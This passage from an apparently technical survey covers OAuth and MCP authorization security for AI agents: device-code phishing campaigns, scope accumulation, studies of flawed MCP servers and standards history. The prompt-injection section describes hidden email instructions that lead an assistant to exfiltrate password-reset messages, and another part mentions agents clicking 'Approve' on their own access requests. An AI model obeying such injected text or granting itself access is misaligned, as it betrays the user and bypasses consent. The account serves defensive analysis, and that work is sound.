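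DeMarre suggested that approval pages say "An application calling itself Google, Inc." and show the callback address. MCP now requires this in part. In January 2012 he offered to write a section for the group's security guidance, but he never did. A week after the worm, he apologised and raised the subject again. Lodderstedt replied in *Phishing with Client Application Name Spoofing* (2017) that he would add the threat to the new security draft.

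### Device codes and whose screen shows them

A television or a program on a remote server may have no browser in which to run the usual flow. Denniss (2019), in *OAuth 2.0 Device Grant*, standardised a method for such cases, known as the device flow. Suppose the assistant runs on a remote machine. It first asks the authorization server for a pair of codes:

```
POST /device_authorization
Host: login.example

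client_id=day-assistant
&scope=calendar.read
```

The server replies:

```
{
  "device_code": "7fKq0vYtR2mLx9",
  "user_code": "KTRW-PLQX",
  "verification_uri": "https://login.example/device",
  "expires_in": 900,
  "interval": 5
}
```

The rest of the flow takes three steps:

1. The assistant shows the user the short `user_code` and the address, and keeps the `device_code` to itself.
2. She opens the address on her phone, logs in, types the short code and approves the request.
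3. Meanwhile, the assistant sends the `device_code` to the token endpoint every five seconds. The server replies that approval is pending until the user has finished, and then sends the tokens.

An attacker can make the first request himself and send the user the short code with a false explanation. If the user types it into the real page, the server sends the tokens to the attacker.

The server can't detect this because the flow deliberately separates the program requesting access from the browser where the user approves it. The browser never returns to the client, so there is no callback address or `state` value to check. The server receives a valid code from a logged-in user, and that code is the same whether she read it on her television or in an attacker's email. PKCE wouldn't help either, because the attacker started the flow and would hold the verifier.

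#### The campaign of 2024 and 2025

Microsoft's *Storm-2372 conducts device code phishing campaign* (2025) described a group that had used this method since August 2024 against governments, defence companies, universities and others. The attackers contacted people through WhatsApp, Signal or Teams, posing as somebody prominent in the target's field. They then emailed a Teams meeting invitation that presented the device code as the meeting ID.

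The group used the resulting tokens to search victims' mail for words such as "password", "secret" and "ministry", and copied the messages it found. It also used the victims' accounts to send more invitations to their colleagues. In February 2025 it began requesting tokens under the client identifier of Microsoft's Authentication Broker, which let it register its own device in the victim's organisation and obtain a longer-lasting credential. In July 2026 Microsoft assessed that the group was part of Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

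Comparing the locations of the two machines might reveal some attacks, but the group used proxies in its targets' regions. Denniss recommended telling the user that she is authorizing a device and asking her to confirm that she has the device with her, but a user who believes she is joining a meeting may still confirm.

The codes expire after 15 minutes, which limited earlier attacks because victims often opened the email too late. Microsoft later described a larger campaign in which a phishing page requested a fresh code only when the victim clicked the link. The page often copied the code to her clipboard, so she only had to paste it. If she was already logged in, she didn't have to type her password.

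The IETF's *Best Current Practice for Security of Cross-Device Flows* now requires implementers to assess these risks before they adopt a cross-device flow. Implementers have new reasons to adopt one, because many agents run on remote machines without browsers and A2A already supports the device flow.

### App reviews and administrator approval

Google tightened its review of apps a week after the worm. In July, Google also let business administrators restrict staff to a list of approved apps and began showing a warning for apps it hadn't verified, according to VentureBeat's *Google rolls out new warnings for G Suite and Apps Script* (2017). Moscaritolo (2017), in *After Docs Phishing Scam, Google to Call Out Unverified Apps*, quotes the warning's advice to "only proceed if you know and trust the developer".

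These measures hinder unknown apps, but the first had gaps. According to SecurityWeek, researchers at the security company Proofpoint found that developers could still submit malicious apps under deceptive names after the May changes. A warning also depends on the user knowing who the developer is, and the worm had deceived people about exactly that.

Administrator approval moves the decision to someone who can investigate the app. But administrators see the same broad scopes as users, and one mistaken approval can expose a whole company. Personal accounts have no administrator. Administrators also evaluate the app as it is at the time of review, so their approval can't protect against a later break-in at the developer, as happened at Context.ai, or a proxy that reuses one user's consent for another client.

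Neither measure would have stopped the device code attacks in February 2025. The attackers used the client identifier of Microsoft's own software, so there was no malicious app to reject. Microsoft instead advises organisations to block the device flow wherever they can. This is effective but also cuts off agents that depend on the flow.

### Rich authorization requests

A broad scope gives even a careful user little to judge. Suppose an assistant wants to pay a bill and sends this scope:

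```
scope=payments.write
```

If she approves, the assistant may be able to pay anyone any amount until the token expires. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, published as RFC 9396, let the client describe the payment instead:

```
authorization_details=[
  {
    "type": "payment_initiation",
    "creditorName": "City Power",
    "creditorAccount": { "iban": "(the company's account number)" },
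    "instructedAmount": { "amount": "84.20", "currency": "EUR" },
    "locations": ["https://bank.example/payments"]
  }
]
```

The approval page can now show the user that she is paying €84.20 to City Power, and the bank can refuse any other payment. The `type` field determines which other fields the object may contain. The authorization server must reject types and fields it doesn't recognise, so a client can't add a condition that the server would silently ignore. The server must also tell the client which details it granted.

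A request in this format can still be broader than the client needs. If one object lists reading and writing as actions, and contacts and photos as data, the client gets all four combinations. A client that needs only to read contacts and write photos should send two objects.

Each service defines its own types, so RFC 9396 has no general method for deciding whether one request covers more access than another. For example, `write` may include `read` at some services but not others. An authorization server needs type-specific code to decide whether a new request falls within what the user has already approved.

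RFC 9396 also gives clients no way to find out how to build a valid request. A bank's partners can read its documentation in advance, but an agent may first encounter a service in the middle of a task. The IETF draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (2026) would have servers publish machine-readable definitions of their types, and would let a server that refuses a request return an object for the client to use in its next one. MCP's July 2026 rules don't include RFC 9396, so an MCP server's challenge can name only scopes.

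Detailed requests can also be burdensome. Chen and colleagues give the example of a home with hundreds of devices, where separate permissions for every function would produce a list of thousands. The client also needs the details when it makes the request. An agent planning a picnic can't specify the park or the price until it has compared the options, so it must either delay the request or ask for broader permission at the start.

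### Step-up authorization in MCP

MCP's answer to changing needs is to let clients ask in stages. If the assistant tries to add an event with a token that permits only reading, the calendar's MCP server should reply like this:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
  scope="calendar.write",
  resource_metadata="https://calendar.example/
    .well-known/oauth-protected-resource"
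```

The assistant then sends the user back to the authorization server and repeats the call with the new token. Model Context Protocol tells the client to calculate its new request as follows:

new request = scopes requested before ∪ scopes in the challenge

The symbol ∪ means that the client combines the two sets. It must because the server may name only the scopes that the current call requires. If the assistant asked for `calendar.write` alone, its new token might no longer permit reading. Tabata counts this rule among the clarifications in the July revision that support long-running work.

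Over a few weeks, one user's requests might develop like this:

| Task | Scope in the challenge | Scopes the assistant requests |
|---|---|---|
| Find a free afternoon | `calendar.read` | `calendar.read` |
| Add a dentist's appointment | `calendar.write` | `calendar.read calendar.write` |
| Invite a friend to dinner | `contacts.read` | `calendar.read calendar.write contacts.read` |
| Clear out old events | `calendar.delete` | All three and `calendar.delete` |

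If she then asks for another free afternoon, the assistant uses a token that can delete her events. Each scope request was reasonable at the time, but the step-up rules don't remove a scope after a task.

The union may even include a permission the user refused. The rule for calculating a new request uses the scopes the client previously *requested*, while another passage in the same specification refers to scopes previously *granted*. If the authorization server lets users approve scopes individually and a user declines `calendar.delete`, a client that follows the first wording will ask for it again at the next step-up.

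A careful client can limit the accumulation by using its refresh token to request an access token with only `calendar.read` when it looks for the free afternoon, though the refresh token would still cover all the accumulated scopes. Requesting the narrower token would fit MCP's general advice to request only necessary scopes, but the step-up procedure doesn't include it.

#### When the first challenge names no scope

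Permissions can also be too broad from the start. MCP servers "should" name the required scopes in their first reply, but they don't have to. If a server leaves them out, the client should request every scope listed under `scopes_supported` in the server's metadata file. If that list is missing too, the client sends no scope, and the authorization server applies its default or refuses.

In the Model Context Protocol, `scopes_supported` is meant to list only the minimum scopes needed for basic use. But the name suggests a complete list, so a developer may reasonably enter every scope the server supports. A client would then ask for permission to delete events before the user had asked it to do anything. All the tools would still work, so no error would reveal the mistake to the developer.

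The client must also treat the scopes in a challenge as authoritative, which gives a malicious server some influence over what the user sees on the consent screen. For example, a notes server could include `calendar.write` in its challenge when one authorization server handles both notes and calendar. If the authorization server restricts the token's audience to the notes service, the token won't work at the calendar service. If the authorization server ignores the `resource` parameter, the notes service may receive a token that can change the user's calendar.

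More frequent requests keep permissions narrower, but each one interrupts the user and gives her another page to approve out of habit. Under MCP, servers should therefore name all the scopes for one operation together, and clients should stop after a few failed attempts.

### Valid tokens and injected instructions

Even a well-chosen scope can't control why an agent uses it. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user.

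Suppose a user asks her assistant to summarise the morning's email. One message contains hidden instructions for the model to find her password-reset messages and send them in a web request to attacker.example. The assistant searches her mail with a token whose audience, expiry and scope are all correct. If the mail service requires proof that the assistant holds a key, the assistant supplies that too. *Agent Auth*, a blog post by GJ, a co-founder of the software company Apideck, says that a scope such as `mail.read` "looks identical whether the agent is summarizing your inbox or exfiltrating it".

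Withholding permission to send email doesn't stop an assistant from passing the text of messages to another tool it has access to, such as a web tool. The mail service's authorization server approved access to the messages, and the user may have connected the web tool separately. The host that runs the assistant can monitor the whole sequence, but neither service can.

#### Narrower authority or controls in the host

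One view is that better authorization can contain much of the damage. Chen and colleagues suggest "bounded capabilities", in which the user approves limits in advance, such as $100 for picnic supplies within a 10-mile radius. The agent would make detailed requests as it worked, and the authorization server would check each against those limits. For actions that are costly or hard to reverse, they want the service to verify proof that the user approved the exact details before it acts. An injected instruction to pay somebody else would then fail, even if it had completely misled the model.

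Tabata also argues that MCP doesn't need a fundamentally new model and that organisations can apply existing OAuth practice to it. His argument covers trust between servers and long-term access, but not prompt injection.

The opposing view is that authorization ends too early, because the mail service's token check can't control where a message's text goes after the service returns it. The host has to restrict that, for example by blocking requests to unknown sites after the model has read untrusted text. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind, proposed such a system, called CaMeL. It derives the plan of tool calls from the user's request, so that text retrieved later can't change the plan, and it tracks where data came from before passing it to another tool.

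GJ describes a simpler control at Apideck, whose MCP server leaves delete operations out of the tool list it gives to a read-only agent. No prompt can make the agent call a tool it doesn't have, but the agent can still leak what it reads.

Finer authorization works when the harmful action differs from the intended one in something the service can check, such as a payment's recipient or a file's folder. In the email example, the assistant might run the same search whether it is summarizing the mail or stealing it. A narrower grant, such as one covering only that morning's mail, could put fewer messages at risk, but it couldn't separate the two uses. Separating them takes controls in the host, which depend on choices by the host's maker that the mail service can't verify from a token.

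### Approval from an absent user

An agent may reach a costly step hours after its user has left. Chen and colleagues describe a user who asks for a picnic plan on Monday morning. On Tuesday afternoon, the agent has chosen a park, and the user receives a request for `parks.book` and `calendar.write`. The request doesn't mention the picnic, which she may have forgotten, so it could easily be phishing. She might want to know which park the agent chose and what it costs, but she can only grant or deny the request.

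Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a standard from the OpenID Foundation, specifies how to deliver such a request. The agent sends the authorization server an identifier for the user and the action it proposes to take. The server contacts the user, typically on her phone, and the agent waits or works on something else until she answers. According to GJ, Auth0, a login company, has offered this to agent developers since November 2025, and users can approve requests by email or in its phone app.

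RFC 9396 also allows detailed requests in CIBA, so the user's phone could show the park and the price. The agent still has to supply an accurate explanation, and OAuth has no standard field that links the request to Monday's instruction in a way the server can verify. As with the device flow, the user approves on a different device from the one that made the request. If prompts are frequent, she may also get used to accepting them without reading them.

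Some agents can operate the user's browser. If she is logged in, the agent might click "Approve" on its own request for more access. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend a confirmation the agent can't perform, such as a fingerprint scan.

### Signed mandates for payments

For purchases, Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It uses *mandates*, signed statements of what the user has authorised, which merchants and payment companies can check and keep as evidence in a dispute. The first version had two main ways for a user to authorise a purchase:

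- If the user is present, the merchant signs the contents and price of the cart, and she signs the same cart with a key on her device. This is a *cart mandate*.
- If she will be absent, she signs an *intent mandate* beforehand. It sets conditions such as the kind of product, a price limit and an expiry date, and the agent may buy something that meets them.

A third statement, the *payment mandate*, tells the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

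A cart mandate comes close to the proof that Chen and colleagues want for high-risk actions. If injected text makes the agent change the seller or the price, the user's signature no longer matches the cart, but she still has to read the cart before signing it.

An intent mandate gives weaker protection because the user hasn't seen the purchase. Suppose she authorises a hotel in Lisbon for up to €150 a night. Hidden text in a hotel's listing could lead the agent to choose a poor room at €149, and the purchase would meet every condition she signed. She could add conditions on location or reviews, but then the agent would save her less work.

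Several agents can also break a limit together without any one of them exceeding it. Chen and colleagues describe a user who allows 100 units for a trip and leaves the split between flight and hotel open. If the flight agent spends 70 and the hotel agent 60, each has stayed under 100, but the trip costs 130. To prevent this, both agents' services would have to check a shared record of the remaining budget before each payment. No standard specifies how services run by different companies should keep that record.

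## How often deployed servers repeat known flaws

Most of the OAuth failures described so far have known fixes, such as exact redirect matching and PKCE, but these protect users only on servers that apply them. Researchers have probed public servers and analysed published code to measure how many servers use them.

### OAuth providers before MCP

*OAuch* (Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen, 2022), published two years before MCP appeared, reports tests of 100 public OAuth providers, 75 from the 10,000 highest-ranked websites and 25 from the top million. A person registers the testing tool, also called OAuch, as an ordinary client, and the tool then deliberately breaks the rules. Each of its 113 tests checks one rule from the OAuth standards. In one test, the tool requests a token without presenting its client secret, and a provider that issues the token fails.

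On average, providers failed 20% of the tests for mandatory rules, 56% for recommended rules and 81% for optional ones. Popular sites did no better than obscure ones. Providers that also supported OpenID Connect failed fewer mandatory tests (16%), perhaps because that standard has its own conformance tests.

The tool also compared each provider's protections with the published list of OAuth threats and found that 97 of the 100 providers had no protection against at least one threat. The analysis assumed a very powerful attacker and clients that took no precautions of their own, so an attacker could not necessarily break into all 97. But when the researchers tried four attacks on providers that the tool had marked as vulnerable, nearly all succeeded. Of the 21 providers that supported PKCE, nine were open to the downgrade attack. Three of these had fixed the flaw before the researchers tried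 the attack, and it worked on the other six.

Only about half of the providers rotated refresh tokens, and 44% of those still accepted the old token. The rest refused it, but none revoked the newer token, though the standard requires it. A thief who used a stolen token before the legitimate client did would have kept access.

Many operators didn't know about the missing protections. Others didn't want to break existing clients, or left the protections to client developers. Some said they ignored the security best practices because the document was only a draft. That reason no longer applies, since Lodderstedt and colleagues published it as RFC 9700 in January 2025.

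A follow-up study, *Revisiting OAuth 2.0 Compliance* (Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen, 2023), found that providers had become more compliant over two years, although a substantial number still lacked basic protections. Old features also persist in documentation. API Evangelist (2026) examined 14,195 published API descriptions and found that 775 still listed the implicit flow, or 28.9% of those that used OAuth. OAuch had found the flow enabled at 37% of providers. The two figures don't establish a decline, because they cover different services and a published description may be out of date.

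### Finding MCP servers on the public internet

Zhou and colleagues looked for remote MCP servers with FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index machines connected to the internet. Searches for text typical of MCP produced 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each one the message that opens an MCP connection, and 7,973 replied as an MCP server would. They checked 100 of these by hand and found one that had been misidentified.

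| Access control | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Waxell's *MCP Server Authentication* (2026) points out that the 40.55% of servers without authentication aren't breaking MCP's rules. They may also be harmless, because a server that offers only public information doesn't need a login. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined were tests or demonstrations, but one that was meant for internal use gave anyone who connected access to more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and physical addresses. The researchers had not yet checked the remaining open servers, so the share that expose private data is unknown.

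Fewer than a third of the servers in this count use OAuth. The 29% that use a static key give users no standard way to log in, approve limited access and link their accounts to different assistants, so most of OAuth's fixes don't apply to those servers.

The search engines can also miss servers behind firewalls or content delivery networks, which sit between a website and its visitors. Large companies often use such networks, so the count may underrepresent the servers with the most users.

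### From 2,428 servers to 119

Zhou and colleagues tested only OAuth servers that supported dynamic registration, because registering by hand with each of the others would have taken too long. Most of the remaining servers then dropped out for practical reasons:

| Step | Servers |
|---|---|
| Used OAuth | 2,428 |
| Did not advertise dynamic registration | −1,310 |
| Duplicated another server | −387 |
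| Restricted access to a company's own users | −316 |
| Failed to connect or run | −207 |
| Advertised a registration address that didn't work | −50 |
| Turned out to need no authentication | −32 |
| Sent a reply without involving the user | −7 |
| Tested | 119 |

About a third of the servers that advertised dynamic registration were duplicates. The researchers removed duplicates only at this stage, so the count of 7,973 probably includes many services more than once.

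The testers connected to each server with the Copilot assistant in VS Code and recorded the traffic. Their software grouped the messages into complete flows and separated the assistant's flow with the MCP server from any second flow between that server and another service. Some flaws were visible in the recorded traffic. To find others, the software altered requests, for example by registering a foreign callback or sending the same authorization code twice. The testers inspected approval pages by hand.

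The researchers confirmed 325 of the software's 379 alerts and rejected the other 54. They used their own accounts and stopped before reaching anyone else's data.

### Nine kinds of flaw

Every one of the 119 servers had at least one confirmed flaw. In the table below, "old" means an error that ordinary OAuth servers also make, and "agent" means one that comes mainly from the way agents connect to services:

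| Flaw | Servers | Share | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets anyone register a client with any callback | 114 | 95.8% | Agent |
| Accepts requests with no PKCE challenge or with the "plain" method | 81 | 68.1% | Old |
| Does not show the callback address on the approval page | 72 | 60.5% | Agent |
| Accepts a callback that differs from the registered one | 28 | 23.5% | Old |
| Accepts a client identifier it never issued | 12 | 10.1% | Old |
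| Requires PKCE from the assistant but omits it upstream | 12 | 10.1% | Agent |
| Keeps the assistant's callback in an unprotected `state` value | 7 | 5.9% | Agent |
| Accepts an authorization code more than once | 6 | 5.0% | Old |
| Has a missing or predictable `state` value | 3 | 2.5% | Old |

These counts add up to 335, although Zhou and colleagues give the total as 325.

The researchers count weak PKCE enforcement as specific to MCP because agents often run on users' computers and can't keep a client secret. They treat unknown client identifiers as a problem of dynamic registration. But weak PKCE enforcement was common among the providers in the 2022 study, and a server that doesn't look up its clients would be at fault under any form of registration. Counting both as old errors raises the number of old errors from the researchers' 37 to 130, out of 335 instances.

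The two upstream flaws look rarer in the table than they are among the servers that could have them. Only 81 of the 119 servers connected to another service through a second OAuth flow, and about one in seven of those lacked upstream PKCE. Forty servers kept callback details inside `state`, and seven of them did not protect those details against tampering.

On several old errors, the MCP servers did better than the providers in the 2022 study:

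| Behaviour | 100 OAuth providers, 2022 | 119 MCP servers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't match callbacks exactly | 47% | 24% |
| Accepts a code more than once | 14% | 5% |
| Doesn't insist on properly hashed PKCE | 100% | 68% |
| Supports dynamic registration | 0% | 100%, by selection |

The tests weren't identical, so small differences mean little. In the callback tests, 15 of the 28 MCP servers accepted an attacker's domain, while the other 13 accepted lesser changes, such as a callback to a page that didn't exist. Still, nothing in the comparison suggests that developers of MCP servers handle ordinary OAuth worse than established providers did. The MCP developers may have benefited from newer software libraries and clearer advice.

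### An open redirect and missing PKCE

About a third of the servers had flaws in at least three of the study's four categories, and an attacker can sometimes combine them. One server let AI tools create, read, change and delete documents in a user's workspace. It accepted callbacks that the client hadn't registered, and it didn't insist on PKCE. Zhou and colleagues describe how an attacker could take over an account there:

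1. The attacker takes a normal authorization link, replaces the callback with an address he controls and deletes the PKCE challenge.
2. The user opens the link and approves the request on the service's real page.
3. The server sends the authorization code to the attacker's address.
4. He exchanges the code without a verifier and receives a token for her workspace.

The researchers present the flaw, CVE-2025-69898, as a case in which weak PKCE enforcement made an open redirect worse. But the redirect alone would probably have been enough, since an attacker who writes the authorization request can also supply his own PKCE challenge.

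### What the finding about every server rests on

The most common flaw, open registration with any callback, is close to what the protocol recommended. RFC 7591 recommends open registration and MCP's early revisions recommended that RFC's registration method, so a server that followed this advice without a list of permitted domains will accept an attacker's callback. Seven of the nine vulnerability identifiers that Zhou and colleagues obtained concern the resulting attack. The flaw appears in 114 of 119 servers, so the main cause is probably their shared design and the default settings of common OAuth software, more than carelessness by individual developers.

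Even excluding the registration flaw, at least 102 servers (86%) had the PKCE flaw, the approval-page flaw or both.

The PKCE figure includes servers that accept the "plain" method, which MCP permits for clients that can't compute the hash. Zhou and colleagues elsewhere put the share that accept requests with no challenge at 67.5%, so nearly all of the 81 servers probably do. These servers may still protect an agent against simple interception of its code if it sends a proper challenge, as MCP requires. The danger is greater for agents that omit the challenge, and for those exposed to the downgrade attack because they don't check `state`.

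The study dates from May 2026, two months before MCP deprecated dynamic registration. If operators have since closed their registration addresses or restricted callbacks, the 96% figure is out of date. But the new MCP revision doesn't change servers that are already running. It also gives operators no new reason to fix redirect matching or reused codes, because earlier rules already covered both.

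The 119 servers aren't a random sample either. The 1,310 OAuth servers that didn't advertise dynamic registration may belong to companies that review each client, and the 316 with restricted access may have stricter controls. Several of the tested servers may also run the same OAuth software, in which case one bad default would appear many times. The results also count every server equally, regardless of how many people use it.

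Judging by this sample, a public MCP server that lets any client register itself will very likely accept a callback from anyone, and often has a second weakness. For other OAuth servers, the study shows only that these mistakes occur in practice, not how often.

It also does not give an estimate for A2A, which Zhou and colleagues leave to future work. Because A2A leaves credentials to the calling agent, how often these flaws occur there would depend on which authorization servers its users choose.

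### Servers that don't check who is calling

A server can handle the OAuth flow correctly when one user authorizes it, then use that authorization for anyone who can reach the server. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) call this *caller identity confusion*. In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, they looked for it in the source code of 6,137 MCP server projects.

Their software finds the point where a tool call starts running code, then follows the code to any sensitive operation, such as reading a file or running a command. It checks whether the server authorizes the caller along the way. When it can't tell from the code alone, it runs the server and tries the call.

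It classed 2,846 projects, or 46.4%, as vulnerable. The percentages in the study's detailed breakdown imply that only about 5,400 of the projects received a classification, which would raise the share to about 53%. The breakdown has three kinds of vulnerable project, and some projects apparently fall under more than one:

- 1,279 made no authorization check.
- 242 checked once, usually at startup, and reused the result for every later call.
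- 1,639 checked while running, but incompletely or against information left in memory by earlier calls.

In one example, a server for the workplace chat service Slack logged in at startup with a powerful token. Anyone who could call the server's tools could read and post messages through the token's account without having the token itself. Slack would receive only valid requests from the server.

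These figures describe published code, and many of the projects may never have run on a public address. A local server that reads a key from the settings file and serves a single user would count as vulnerable in this study, even though it follows MCP's advice for local servers. It becomes dangerous if its owner exposes it to a network, or if an untrusted program on the same computer can call it. The term "confusion" also fits poorly for the projects with no authorization check, since no user had granted them anything that a stranger could reuse.

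Huang and colleagues also examined 87 popular MCP-related projects, each with more than 1,000 stars on GitHub, and found that eight had authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely. That rate, about 9%, is much lower, but it counts only flaws with that consequence. Popular projects weren't safer in the larger set, where only 35% of those with more than 1,000 stars passed, compared with 48% of those with 50 or fewer.

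### Missing rules in the official libraries

Many developers use one of MCP's official development kits instead of writing the protocol's messages themselves, so an omission in a kit can spread to every program that uses it. In *Compatibility at a Cost*, Yang, Bai and Lu (2026) divided the June 2025 specification into 275 clauses and checked the kits for ten programming languages against them. Their software extracted the relevant functions and the conditions under which the code calls them, and a language model then judged whether the code implemented each clause.

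The software reported 1,270 omissions, from 80 in the Go kit to more than 200 in the PHP kit. Human reviewers checked 200 of the reports and agreed with 86% of them. Only about a fifth of the omissions concerned unconditional requirements. The rest concerned recommended, optional or conditional clauses, which a kit can often leave out and still conform to the specification.

A second step, which also used a language model, rated 1,265 of the 1,270 omissions as exploitable. Because it rated nearly all of them exploitable, this step does little to separate dangerous omissions from harmless ones, and the human reviewers had checked only whether the clauses were missing. Yang and colleagues' reports to maintainers are firmer evidence. They submitted 26, and maintainers acknowledged 20 and gave five of them high priority.

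Most of the clauses don't involve OAuth, but one of the high-priority reports does. MCP forbids a client to send a server any token that didn't come from that server's own authorization server. The Python kit checked only that it had an unexpired token, so an assistant built with it could send the user's calendar token to a recipe service. If the calendar accepted bearer tokens, the recipe service could then read the user's events. The calendar's audience check wouldn't prevent this, because the token was meant for the calendar.

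## How standards bodies specified and corrected these protocols

Some of the flaws that researchers found in MCP servers and libraries came from careless programming, but others came from the specifications. MCP's early advice was to let any client register itself, and the 2015 PKCE standard allowed servers to skip PKCE for older clients. These dangers had often been debated before the specifications were published.

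### What MUST, SHOULD and MAY require

IETF documents put certain words in capitals to show how binding a rule is, and MCP uses the same words. Bradner (1997), in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*, defined them:

- MUST marks an absolute requirement.
- SHOULD allows exceptions, but only if the developer has a valid reason and has weighed the consequences.
- MAY leaves the choice open. A program that includes the option must still work with one that doesn't.

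In RFC 2119, Bradner asked specification writers to use words like "MUST" sparingly, only where programs couldn't otherwise work together or where a choice could cause harm. He warned that the security effects of ignoring a rule "may be very subtle", and asked writers to explain them because most developers weren't part of the discussion that produced the rule. Many OAuth 2.0 providers skipped one such rule, which required them to check the redirect URI a second time when the client exchanged its authorization code for a token.

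A MUST in a specification applies only to the party it names, and only if that party follows the specification. Authorization is optional in MCP, so its strictest authorization rules don't apply to a server without authorization. Some of the rules are for authorization servers, which are often general login products whose makers never promised to follow MCP. Similarly, the client MUST send the `resource` parameter, but only the authorization server can restrict the token's audience, and the rule that it do so is a SHOULD.

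OAuth 2.0 (Hardt) also made later repairs harder by requiring authorization servers to ignore any request parameter they don't recognise. This lets new clients work with old servers, but it also means an old server drops new security parameters, such as PKCE challenges and `resource` values, without returning an error. RFC 9396, the standard for detailed permission requests, instead has servers reject details they don't understand, so the connection fails rather than going ahead unprotected.

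### How OAuth 2.0 became a framework

OAuth 2.0 defined four ways to obtain a token and allowed extensions to add more. It did not specify how a client registers or finds a server's addresses, or what a token contains. A protocol with just ten independent yes-or-no options has 1,024 possible configurations, and nobody tests them all.

The OAuth 2.0 standard warns of "a wide range of non-interoperable implementations". In January 2012, Justin Richer called the phrase "a bit overdramatic" and suggested pointing readers to companion documents that would fill the gaps. Eran Hammer, then the standard's editor, refused and agreed only to add the words "on its own". *Re: AD Review of -22 (part II)* (Hunt, 2012) reproduces the exchange, in which Hammer wrote that a claim of OAuth 2.0 compliance "is meaningless". He had seen products described as OAuth that only swapped one signed statement for another,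 with no user involved.

Phil Hunt of Oracle was less worried. In 2012 developers wrote each client for one particular service, so its OAuth code was tied to that service anyway. He expected toolkits to separate the OAuth code from the service in time, and thought "fuzzy interoperability" was acceptable until then.

### Hammer's resignation and Tschofenig's reply

Hammer resigned in June 2012 and published his reasons on 26 July under the title "OAuth 2.0 and the Road to Hell". In the opening, which Financial Cryptography reproduced, he described "a case of death by a thousand cuts" and compared OAuth 2.0 to WS-*, a family of standards for business software with a reputation for needless complexity.

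He objected to the removal of signatures, and to a design with so many options that two correct implementations might not work together. He also blamed the working group's membership. The web developers behind OAuth 1.0 had all left as the work dragged on, and almost everyone who remained came from enterprise software, according to a passage SM (2012) quoted on the IETF's list in *Re: Oauth blog post*. In January he had accused members of serving a "corporate overlord" and of refusing any compromise that meant changing products already in development.

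Hannes Tschofenig, who co-chaired the group, answered that Hammer had stepped down as editor because the group rejected some of his design decisions, especially one about security. "Nothing uncommon so far," Tschofenig (2012) wrote. He responded to the accusation of corporate control by pointing out that the IETF charges no membership fee. People who stay for years usually have an employer paying for their time, and Hammer's had been Yahoo. Another participant, Dale Worley, complained that companies selling products dominate standards work, and said the people who use a standard should shape it. Tschofenig replied that most developers who use TLS call a library and have never read the specification, and that he hoped OAuth would work the same way (quoted in Bray, 2012).

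Yaron Sheffer, who had started the thread, thought the IETF should examine the complaint regardless of who was right about the people involved. He drew three claims from it for the IETF to answer (Sheffer, 2012): that enterprise needs had been forced on a web protocol, that the IETF's security specialists had given it too little help, and that simple protocols become complicated at the IETF.

Hammer had expected OAuth 2.0 to spread anyway. Slashdot's *OAuth 2.0 Standard Editor Quits, Takes Name Off Spec* quotes his prediction of "widespread adoption" for lack of alternatives, and Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple all came to use it. He was also right that implementations would not interoperate, though this mattered less than he feared. In January 2015, Parecki still found in *So you implemented an OAuth 2.0 API* that most implementations were incompatible, but similar enough that developers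 had few new concepts to learn at each service. These differences were tolerable while a person wrote the code for each service, but they are not for an agent that first encounters a service in the middle of a task. Much of MCP's authorization text fills in the registration and discovery steps that OAuth 2.0 left undefined.

His forecast of "major security failures", which Carvalho passed on, came true, but only partly for the reasons he gave. Signatures wouldn't have stopped the Google Docs worm or loose redirect matching. His complaint about options was more accurate, since many later fixes removed an option or made it compulsory.

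Tschofenig was right that most developers would depend on libraries. But a library's bad defaults also spread to every program that uses it, as the studies of MCP software found. His point about free membership doesn't really answer Hammer, because a small company that can join for free still can't spare someone for three years of mailing list arguments.

### The path to RFC 9700

After publishing OAuth 2.0 in 2012, the IETF issued its corrections in separate documents: a threat model in 2013, PKCE in 2015, advice for phone and desktop apps in 2017 and the issuer value in 2022. Developers had to know which later documents changed the original.

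Work on a single set of advice was under way by May 2017, when Torsten Lodderstedt promised to add consent phishing to it. The IETF's log of its progress, *OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Labunets, Fett and colleagues, 2025), shows how long the last steps took:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 3 November 2023 | Tschofenig reports broad agreement in the group and requests publication |
| 18 December 2023 | The responsible area director reviews the draft |
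| 8 February 2024 | The IETF asks everyone for final comments, due in two weeks |
| 16 May 2024 | The steering group discusses it |
| 14 June 2024 | The steering group approves it |
| 30 January 2025 | The IETF publishes it as RFC 9700 |

More than seven months passed between approval and publication. The steering group's comments were mostly editorial. One member, Mahesh Jethanandani, objected to the phrase "not RECOMMENDED" because the "not" was in lower case. More usefully, Éric Vyncke suggested describing the attacks before the rules so that non-experts could follow the reasoning, but the published version puts the rules first.

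The slow part came earlier, and some of it was productive. Tschofenig's report mentions long discussions that sometimes "required new standardization efforts" to settle an open question. But some operators cited the advice's draft status as a reason to ignore it.

The number of specifications keeps growing. Jones and Dzhuvinov (2025), in *The Cambrian Explosion of OAuth and OpenID Specifications*, counted 101 finished or nearly finished specifications in OAuth, OpenID and related fields, 31 of them for OAuth itself. They observe that opposing a proposal takes far more effort than letting it through. One participant in their workshop feared new specifications because customers would ask him to support them.

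Opposing new specifications can also do harm. Anthony Nadalin argued in 2011 for making `state` compulsory, but by 2016 he thought OAuth had too many specifications. According to Jones and Dzhuvinov, he tried and failed to stop PKCE and delayed the resource metadata format by eight years. MCP now relies on both PKCE and the metadata format.

### FAPI, a narrower profile with tests

A *profile* is a document that takes an existing standard and removes choices from it. The best-known profile of OAuth is FAPI, which the OpenID Foundation, the organisation behind OpenID Connect, developed for banking. It published version 1.0 in 2021 and version 2.0 in February 2025. FAPI 2.0 settles many questions that general OAuth leaves open:

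| Question | OAuth 2.0 with RFC 9700 | FAPI 2.0 |
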